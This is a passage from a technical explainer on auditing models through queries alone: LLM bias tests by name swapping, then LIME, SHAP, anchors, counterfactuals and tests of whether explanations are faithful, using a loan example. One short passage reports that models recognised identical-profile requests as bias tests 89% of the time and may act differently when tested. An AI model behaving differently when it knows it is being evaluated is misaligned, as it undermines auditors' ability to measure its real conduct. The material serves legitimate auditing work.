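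Realistic detail in the prompt can also produce bias that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found little bias in simple hiring prompts. When they added a real company's name, location and culture to the prompts, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed a similar gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

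The result of a paired test also depends on how the test signals identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. However, long lists of names from three sources changed the answers in almost the same way.

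With only one name per group, a tester cannot separate the effect of the group from that of the particular name, so Young and Matthews used several. Some ambiguity remains even with more names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cautions that a Hispanic name may also affect whether a person seems native-born.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by changing only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. When the models ranked candidates, the estimated effect of being listed first was about twice the largest group difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more. A tester who asks for rankings should therefore vary the order of the candidates.

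*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit methods on ten leading models and concludes that they detect bias but do not reliably agree on which models are worse. This disagreement makes it risky to choose between models based on a single audit.

### Artificial pairs and historical records

A common objection is that artificial pairs are unlike real cases. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* acknowledges that its cases, which a language model wrote, may not reflect the complexity of clinical practice. In *AgentFairBench*, a clinician rejected three of the triage labels because triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away. Models may also recognise the test and behave differently than they would in normal use. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of a request to rank identical profiles, the models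 described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

In her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, describes an alternative to paired tests: using all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated actual people. Such records keep the links between sex, postcode and work history that a paired test breaks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* supports using real data and reports that synthetic datasets tend to hide disparities.

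In historical records, people in the two groups differ in many ways at once, a problem that paired tests avoid. The records also lack repayment outcomes for refused applicants, and often omit the applicants' groups. The lender can run the language model on its 2,000 past applications unaltered to measure the gap in decisions between the real groups, then change only the names in the same applications to test whether the names themselves affect decisions.

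## How can a decision be explained without looking inside the model?

A refused applicant wants to know why the model rejected their application, while a lender choosing between two models wants to know how each treats applications in general. These questions need different methods because an input that matters little overall can still decide a single case. For example, if a loan model uses postcode only to settle borderline applications, postcode will hardly affect its overall accuracy, yet it may be the whole reason one person is refused.

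A tester can investigate both questions with queries alone, by changing inputs and summarising how the outputs respond.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how many more mistakes a model makes when one of its inputs becomes uninformative. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001. For income in the loan model, the procedure is:

1. Submit all 2,000 applications and record the error rate.
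2. Shuffle the income column, so that applicants receive each other's incomes, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Submit the shuffled applications and subtract the first error rate from the second.

Let $x_i^{\pi,j}$ be application $i$ after shuffling input $j$, and let $L$ be a measure of error. Then

$$\mathrm{Importance}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

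The loan model is wrong about 480 of the 2,000 applicants, or 24%. If shuffling incomes raises the error rate to 33%, the importance of income is 9 percentage points. If shuffling postcodes raises it to 25%, the importance of postcode is 1 point.

When correct answers are missing, as they are for refused applicants, the tester can instead use the flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change after an input's values are shuffled. The flip rate shows how much the model uses that input, but not whether the input makes the model more accurate.

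Shuffling also breaks the links between inputs. An applicant who earns 20,000 and spends 40% of it on debts pays 8,000 a year. If the shuffle changes the income to 150,000 but leaves the ratio at 40%, the implied payments are 60,000, and the file may contain nobody like that. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model has to extrapolate to such cases, and its predictions may be arbitrary.

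Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs. Two strongly correlated inputs and three independent ones had equal weights, so all five should have ranked equally. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a larger weight. It ranked the inputs correctly with linear models, but these extrapolated well because the true relationship was linear.

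One remedy is to shuffle only the part of each input that cannot be predicted from the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a linear regression with interaction terms, fitted to an old dataset of Boston house prices. With ordinary shuffling, a zoning variable was the most important input, with a score of about 220. With restricted shuffling, its score fell to 0.72 and other inputs ranked higher. The results for a random forest on the same data changed much less.

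The restricted version measures only the information that an input adds to the others. In the simulated data, a correlated input has a true restricted importance of 0.033, compared with 0.167 for an independent input with the same weight. Two inputs that largely duplicate each other can therefore both look unimportant even if the model relies on them heavily.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

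Permutation importance gives the size of an input's effect but not its direction. A partial dependence curve shows how the average output changes as one input changes. The tester sets every applicant's income to 20,000 and averages the 2,000 scores, then repeats this at 30,000, 40,000 and so on:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f\big(x_i\text{ with input }j\text{ set to }v\big)$$

A partial dependence curve shows an average effect, so it can hide opposite effects in different cases. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one input raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it equally for the rest. The fitted model's partial dependence curve was almost flat, which wrongly suggested that the input hardly mattered.

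An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate curve for each case. This takes no extra queries, because the partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. On the Boston housing data, the average curve for the age of homes was largely flat, but the individual curves showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and to fall where homes had few.

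ICE curves can also serve as a metamorphic test of the loan model. If the tester recalculates the debt-to-income ratio at each income, no curve should slope down.

If the tester leaves the ratio fixed, these curves have the same weakness as shuffling, because they include combinations of income and debt that no applicant has. Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's actual value with a dot, so a reader can see how far the curve moves away from it.

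### LIME: a simple model around one decision

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) explains one output by fitting a simple model to the outputs of similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Suppose the lender's language model reads an application as a paragraph and returns a probability of approval. LIME then works as follows:

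1. Make several thousand copies of the paragraph, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. Record the model's approval probability for every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a small number of words, say six, and fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which of these words are present.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

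$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists which words it contains, $g$ is the linear model, $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. A coefficient of −0.2 for "redundancy" would mean that, near this application, the word lowers the approval probability by about 20 percentage points.

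Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high accuracy came partly from a quirk of the dataset that would not carry over to other texts.

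The explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose an applicant earns 35,000, and the model's score is flat for incomes below 40,000 but rises steeply above that. A narrow neighbourhood gives income a coefficient of about zero, while a wide one gives it a large positive coefficient. Each coefficient accurately describes the score over a different range of incomes.

LIME can also explain a decision only in terms of the components it varies, such as words in a text or patches in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". LIME greys out patches of the image, and no selection of patches can convey that the colour of the whole picture matters. If the interface returns only a decision, every altered copy of a clear-cut application may get the same answer, in which case all the coefficients will be zero.

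### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses the Shapley value, a 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its output.

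Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ becomes known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the formula averages the change over all possible orders.

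Take a simplified loan model with only two inputs. For one applicant, the approval probability is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.70 with income alone, 0.60 with debt ratio alone and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Debt ratio first | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
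| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Income alone would raise the probability by 0.20, and debt ratio alone by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.40, so 0.10 of the change comes from their combination. The Shapley value splits that 0.10 equally, so income receives 0.25 and debt ratio 0.15.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers together, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. An absent input must receive zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs, that input's number must not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not show how to calculate the output when some inputs are unknown.

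An exact calculation covers every subset of inputs, which means 16 subsets for the full loan model but more than a million for a model with 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a weighted regression like LIME's. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly every input, but Kernel SHAP gives equally high weights to subsets that keep nearly every input and subsets that keep almost none. With four inputs, a subset of one or three inputs has a weight of 0.25, and a subset of two has a weight of 0.125.

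### What replaces an absent input

Most models cannot accept an application with the income left blank, so a tester who wants to treat income as unknown must substitute something for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three choices: values from a background dataset, values from a conditional distribution, and a single reference value. The choice can change the explanation even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

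In the simplified model, income and debt ratio are each either high or low. The table gives the model's approval probability for each combination, with the share of past applicants in brackets. The applicant in the example has a high income and a low debt ratio.

| | Low debt ratio | High debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.90 (40%) | 0.50 (10%) |
| Low income | 0.30 (10%) | 0.15 (40%) |

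**Background dataset.** The tester keeps the applicant's high income, substitutes each past applicant's debt ratio in turn and averages the outputs. Half of all applicants have a low ratio, so the average is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. This figure, used above, gives 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt ratio.

**Conditional distribution.** The tester uses only the debt ratios of past applicants who also have high incomes. Of these applicants, 80% have a low ratio, so the result is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. By the same reasoning, knowing only the debt ratio gives 0.78 instead of 0.60. Income now receives 0.22 and debt ratio 0.18. The two values are closer because each input carries information about the other.

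The difference is clearer for a model that ignores debt ratio and gives every high earner 0.90 and every low earner 0.10. With a background dataset, income receives the whole change of 0.40 and debt ratio receives zero. With a conditional distribution, income receives 0.28 and debt ratio still receives 0.12, because a low debt ratio suggests a high income.

A tester who wants to know which inputs the model uses should therefore prefer a background dataset, but this gives unusual combinations of inputs too much weight. Applicants with a high debt ratio get half the weight in the average of 0.70, but they are only a fifth of real high earners. If no high earner had a high debt ratio, the model's output of 0.50 for that combination would be extrapolation. A conditional distribution avoids such cases, but the tester has to estimate it, which is hard when few past applicants share the same postcode,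 income and years employed.

Extrapolation can produce absurd results. When Borgonovo and colleagues calculated SHAP values for their Boston regression, one house's property-tax rate received a value of 448, although the house's predicted price was only 6.0 (in thousands of dollars). One altered version of the house had a predicted price of about −1,000.

With a single reference, the tester compares the applicant with one other person. If that person has a low income and a high debt ratio, income receives 0.475 and debt ratio 0.275. If that person has a high income and a high debt ratio, income receives zero and debt ratio 0.40. Income receives zero in the second comparison because the two people have the same income, so it cannot explain the difference between the model's outputs for them.

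Sarpong and Commey note that the background and conditional versions agree only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional distribution, then assumed independence to make the calculation practical. Kernel SHAP normally uses a background dataset. "SHAP values" in a vendor's report could therefore mean either version, so the vendor should state which version and background data it used.

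LIME has the same problem with text and images. Deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" reverses the meaning, and a photograph with grey patches is unlike the pictures the model learned from.

### Anchors: conditions that are enough

An anchor is a short if-then rule whose conditions almost always keep the model's decision the same, whatever the other inputs are. For a refused applicant, the anchor might be "if income is below 30,000 and the debt ratio is above 45%, the model refuses." Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed the method in *Anchors* (2018), partly because users cannot tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to.

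Two numbers describe a rule $A$. Its coverage is the share of cases that meet its conditions. Its precision is the share of those cases that get the same output as the original input $x$:

$$\mathrm{precision}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ meets }A\big)$$

If 160 of the 2,000 applications meet the conditions above and the model refuses 155 of them, coverage is 8% and precision is about 97%. *MAnchors* (2025) formalises the task as finding the rule with the greatest coverage whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 95%.

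The search begins with rules that have a single condition. It generates cases that meet each rule and queries the model on them, using more queries for rules whose precision is still uncertain. It then keeps the ten most precise rules, adds another condition to each and repeats. To generate a case, it fixes the inputs named in the rule and copies all the others from one real record. This preserves the relationships among the copied inputs, but not their relationships with the fixed ones.

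On Lending Club data, one anchor was that the model predicted a bad loan when the credit score was 649 or less. Another was that it predicted a good loan when the score was between 649 and 699 and the loan amount was between $5,400 and $10,000.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26people who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict an income model's outputs, but only when they were very confident. After seeing one anchor, participants made predictions 43% of the time, and every prediction was correct. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made predictions 89% of the time, and 68% of those were correct. After a second explanation, 87% of predictions were correct with anchors and 90% with LIME, so the study gives only limited support for anchors on this dataset.

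Near a model's cut-off, anchors become long and cover few cases. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions, including race, sex and occupation. Two anchors can also conflict, meaning that they apply to the same case but predict different outcomes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that a reproduction of their experiments on three datasets found conflicting anchors in each. A lender should check anchors for conflicts before giving them to applicants.

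### Counterfactual explanations: what would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or change their situation, without having to learn how the model works.

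The search looks for an input $c$ that gets the desired output $y$ and is as close as possible to the original $x$:

$$c^{*}=\arg\min_{c}\;\mathrm{loss}\big(f(c),y\big)+\mathrm{dist}(x,c)$$

Because inputs have different units, a common distance measure divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which reflects how much that input typically varies. Suppose this deviation is 10,000 for income and 8 percentage points for debt ratio. A refused applicant earns 38,000 and has a debt ratio of 42%. The model would approve them if their income were 44,000, a distance of 0.6, or if their debt ratio were 36%, a distance of 0.75. The search would therefore return the higher income, although the applicant might find it easier to pay off a debt.

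The nearest change may also be unrealistic. If the applicant's income rises to 44,000 and the ratio stays at 42%, their debt payments must rise from about 16,000 to 18,500 a year. If payments stayed the same, an income of 42,000 would bring the ratio down to 38%, and the model might already approve. Wachter and colleagues' method needs no causal knowledge because it describes only how the model responds, but advice to a real applicant needs to account for how one change affects another.

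A single counterfactual may be useless to someone who cannot make the change it suggests. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) therefore presents a method that searches for several at once, balancing closeness to the original input against variety. This method uses the model's gradients, so it needs white-box access. DiCE, the software library based on it, also offers searches that only need to query the model: random sampling, a genetic algorithm, and a search for similar cases in the training data.

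In an example from DiCE's documentation, a model classes a married woman with a private-sector job as a low earner. One suggested way for her to reach the high-income class is to take a government job and become single. A user should therefore restrict the search, and DiCE lets them specify which inputs may change and within what range.

A tester can also limit which inputs the search may change to see how much one input matters to a decision. If only income can change and the search finds an approval, the applicant's current income was necessary for the refusal. If everything except income can change and no approval exists, the income was sufficient for the refusal. As in a worst-case robustness search, failing to find an approval does not prove that none exists.

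A valid counterfactual always describes the model's behavior correctly, because the model produced the new output, whereas LIME's linear model only approximates that behavior. But a counterfactual describes just one alternative input, and the applicant can't rely on it if the lender updates the model before they reapply.

### Choosing a method

The number of queries matters most when each one costs money. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, SHAP uses 500 queries to explain one output and LIME uses 5,000. Explaining all 2,000 of the language model's decisions would take one million queries with SHAP and ten million with LIME.

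Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs no new queries. It fits one additive model to inputs and outputs the tester already has, hiding randomly chosen inputs during fitting, to learn how much each value helps to predict the output. Like SHAP with a conditional distribution, it can give credit to something the model does not use. This can be an advantage because the lender could add each applicant's group to the data and see whether it helps to predict refusals, even though the model never receives it.

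The table compares the methods on the full loan model, with its four inputs and 2,000 past applications. Some of the assumptions come from *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026).

| Method | Question answered | Number of queries | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Which inputs does the model need to be accurate? | 10,000, with one shuffle per input | Shuffled applications resemble real ones |
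| Partial dependence | How does the average score change with this input? | 20,000 per input, at ten values | The input can vary independently, and opposite effects do not cancel out |
| ICE curves | How does each applicant's score change with this input? | The same 20,000 | The input can vary independently |
| LIME | Which inputs raise or lower this score nearby? | 5,000 per decision by default | The model is roughly linear in the chosen neighbourhood |
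| SHAP | How much does each input add to the baseline score? | 500 per decision by default, or 1,501 for an exact calculation with 100 background applicants | The replacements for absent inputs suit the question |
| Anchors | Which conditions are enough for this decision? | Varies, with more for rules of uncertain precision | The generated cases resemble those the rule will meet |
| Counterfactuals | What change would alter this decision? | Varies with the search | The distance reflects how hard each change is |
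| Rule of Thumb | Which values best predict this decision? | None beyond existing records | The effects of the inputs roughly add up |

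## How can one tell whether an explanation is accurate?

Suppose a model refuses an applicant and SHAP attributes the decision mostly to income. Testers can't compare this explanation with the model's true reasons, because SHAP is needed only when those reasons are unknown. They instead test whether the explanation gets right other things that an accurate one should, such as which inputs change the score most or what the model will decide next.

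Evaluators look at three properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what drives the model's outputs. Stability is the degree to which it stays the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the explainer's random seed or a tiny detail of the input. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in. One measure of complexity is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i=|\phi_i|/\sum_j|\phi_j|$ is input $i$'s share of the total absolute attribution. If a model has four inputs and the shares are 70% for income, 20% for debt ratio and 5% for each of the other two, the entropy is 0.87. If all four shares are equal, it is 1.39, the maximum for four inputs.

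An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. The explanation "your income was too low", given to every refused applicant, is simple and perfectly stable, but it is false for anyone the model refused because of their debts.

### When methods disagree

Many practitioners run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

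$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement}=\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(E_a)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists. If SHAP ranks income first and debt ratio second for an applicant, and LIME reverses the order, feature agreement for the top two is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on photographs, where they shared 95% of the top image segments. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the responses,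 practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

Two explanations can disagree even when both describe the model correctly. For the earlier applicant whose income is in a range where the score is flat, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives income a coefficient of about zero, while SHAP gives it a negative value if most applicants earn enough to score higher. Agreement is only weak evidence that explanations are accurate, because two methods that query the same unrealistic inputs can make the same mistake. A better test is to compare each explanation with the model's behaviour.

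### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes inputs in the explanation's order of importance. If the explanation is faithful, the score should drop quickly. Suppose the loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.90, and an explanation ranks the inputs as income, debt ratio, years employed and postcode. The tester replaces them one at a time with typical values and records the score. The table compares this order with its reverse.

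| Inputs replaced | Score, explanation's order | Score, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Area under the curve | 0.48 | 0.74 |

A smaller deletion area is better. An insertion test starts with all four inputs replaced and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area is better. Here the scores are 0.35, 0.60, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.90, and the area is 0.74. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.26 here.

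These tests usually compare the explanation's order with a random one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 series of sales figures. Removing data points in SHAP's order damaged the forecasts much faster than removing them in random order, and restoring them in SHAP's order repaired the forecasts much faster. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01) and held for five random choices of background data. But the comparison is lenient, since an explanation could beat a random order with several inputs in the wrong place.

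*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that SHAP's average insertion score across the paper's datasets was worse than that of a random explanation. The test replaced features with random draws from a normal distribution, which may have produced inputs unlike any real case.

A general weakness of these tests is that the result can depend on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with this value, and concludes that deletion and insertion scores are currently unreliable. A score may drop because the tester removed something important or because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two attempts to separate these causes. ROAR retrains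 the model without the removed features, so that inputs lacking them are no longer unfamiliar. Like LOCO, it therefore tests new models instead of the one that refused the applicant. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with plausible values. Its developers also found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer, as a cat-shaped hole in a photograph would.

A reader also needs to know which test produced a "faithfulness score", because Sarpong and Commey list several definitions that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, while sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. A third definition requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, which SHAP satisfies by construction. Whether a higher score is better also depends on the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation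 for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text at a time and measures how often the language model's answer flips, so a larger deletion area is better.

According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows only that the kept pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of changes. A developer can also search directly for the order with the best score, and the score is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

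### Tests with a known answer

When the true reasons for a model's decisions are unknown, testers can check an explanation method on a model they built to follow a known rule. For example, they could write a stand-in for the loan model that approves anyone who earns more than 40,000 and uses no other input. A faithful explanation must assign zero importance to the other three inputs. As the earlier comparison showed, SHAP passes this test with a background dataset but fails it with a conditional distribution.

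In a harder version, the tester plants a shortcut by making the stand-in refuse every application whose form number ends in 7, then checks whether the explanations for those refusals mention the form number. These tests can expose a bad explanation method, but a method that passes on a simple stand-in may still fail on a complicated model.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked two questions about ordinary trained models that were narrow enough to answer by running the models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For a given example and feature, they made 20 copies of the example with slightly different values of that feature and ran the network on each. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer the same two questions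 from the attributions alone.

SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. SHAP failed on the first question partly because Bilodeau and colleagues took a high value to mean that raising the feature would increase the output. Even if a higher income always helps, SHAP gives a below-average income a negative value, so this reading would wrongly suggest to every low earner that earning more would not help. Other researchers do read SHAP values this way, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, who also proved a result that covers every possible reading.

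### Why an attribution may not predict nearby behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

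For example, two models might score applicants on income alone. Both give an applicant who earns 38,000 a score of 0.40, and both have an average score of 0.60 over past applicants. If the applicant earned 40,000, the first model's score would rise to 0.45 and the second's would fall to 0.35. Because income is the only input, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 in both models, so the applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether earning 2,000 more would raise the score.

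The theorem extends this to many inputs and to any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant. Suppose a tester uses the attribution to decide which kind the model has. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second kind when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. In the worst case,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the tester has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

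The theorem has two further premises. Some of the background data must lie outside the range of values that the question is about, which is nearly always true. The tester must also know so little about the model that its output could vary in almost any way outside that range. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet this second premise. But if the lender has built its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, the second model in the example is impossible and the theorem does not apply to that question. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attributions may do better on typical models. However, in one very simple family of random curves, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

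Their advice is to define the question precisely and then query the model. The applicant who wants to know about an income of 40,000 needs one query. Broader questions need more. Suppose the tester wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% of its range can move the score by more than 0.01, and the score never changes faster than the input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, $n$ random queries detect such an effect with probability

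$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n$$

Five queries are enough to reach 92%, with no false alarms. If ten inputs can change together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Useful advice can change abruptly

Rejected applicants want an explanation that identifies a change that would get them accepted. People also expect two nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can satisfy both demands for every model.

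One of their examples, based on an author's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, is a program that accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When a photograph fails, the useful advice is to darken the background if it is darker than the person and to lighten it if it is lighter. This advice can be written as a number, negative for "darken" and positive for "lighten". If the number changes smoothly as the background gets lighter, it must pass through zero. At that point the explanation recommends no change, although either change would work.

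In the formal version, users can change their input by at most a fixed distance, and an explanation is useful if it points towards some reachable input with a good enough outcome. A method is stable if its explanations change continuously with the input. By the theorem, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method is both useful and stable. Such a model can be as simple as the photograph checker, which only squares a difference in brightness. Fokkema and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on a rejected photograph that would have passed with a darker background. All of them gave every pixel the same value, so none singled out the background as the part to change.

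The conflict does not arise for every model. If the loan model approves anyone whose weighted sum of income and debt ratio passes a cut-off, each refused applicant has a single nearest approved application, which changes only slightly between similar applicants. The same is true when the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved applications passes only through approved ones.

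For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize usefulness. A counterfactual explanation always identifies a change that works if one is within reach, but the suggestion can change from "earn more" to "reduce your debts" between two similar applicants. The researchers suggest giving several options instead of one. If both applicants receive both suggestions, this difference matters much less.

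### Rankings of correlated inputs

A third limit concerns rankings of features for a model as a whole. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when a developer retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed. They want a ranking with three properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
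- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

The proof assumes that some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and that retraining can reverse their order of importance. Suppose one version of the loan model relies more on income and another relies more on debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for the second model too, which is unfaithful because that model relies more on debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

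The practical importance of the result depends on how often its premise holds. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. They counted any correlated pair, including two features that hardly matter, although their introduction describes this as a change in the "most important feature". Datasets with more features have more such pairs. The share of datasets affected was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, so the lower figure is more relevant to a loan model with four inputs.

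The ranking of correlated features is unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In the Lending Club data, three pairs of features were correlated, but the order within each pair was stable. In artificial credit data where income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, their order changed in 8% of cases, well below the 50% or so that the paper's introduction suggests for such features.

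Explanations can still be unstable for many applicants when several inputs carry nearly the same information. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have been given a different main reason for the refusal depending on which model the lender used.

One remedy for unstable feature rankings is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features are too close to separate. On a German credit dataset, this reduced the reversal rate for one pair of features from 40% to zero. On Taiwanese credit-card data, two almost identical monthly bills still changed order 16% of the time. Averaging also requires access to the training data and the learning algorithm, and it describes what the lender's training procedure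 tends to produce. A refused applicant needs to know about the specific model that refused them, and a ranking that changes with retraining may still be accurate for that model.

### Explanations that move while the fit score stays the same

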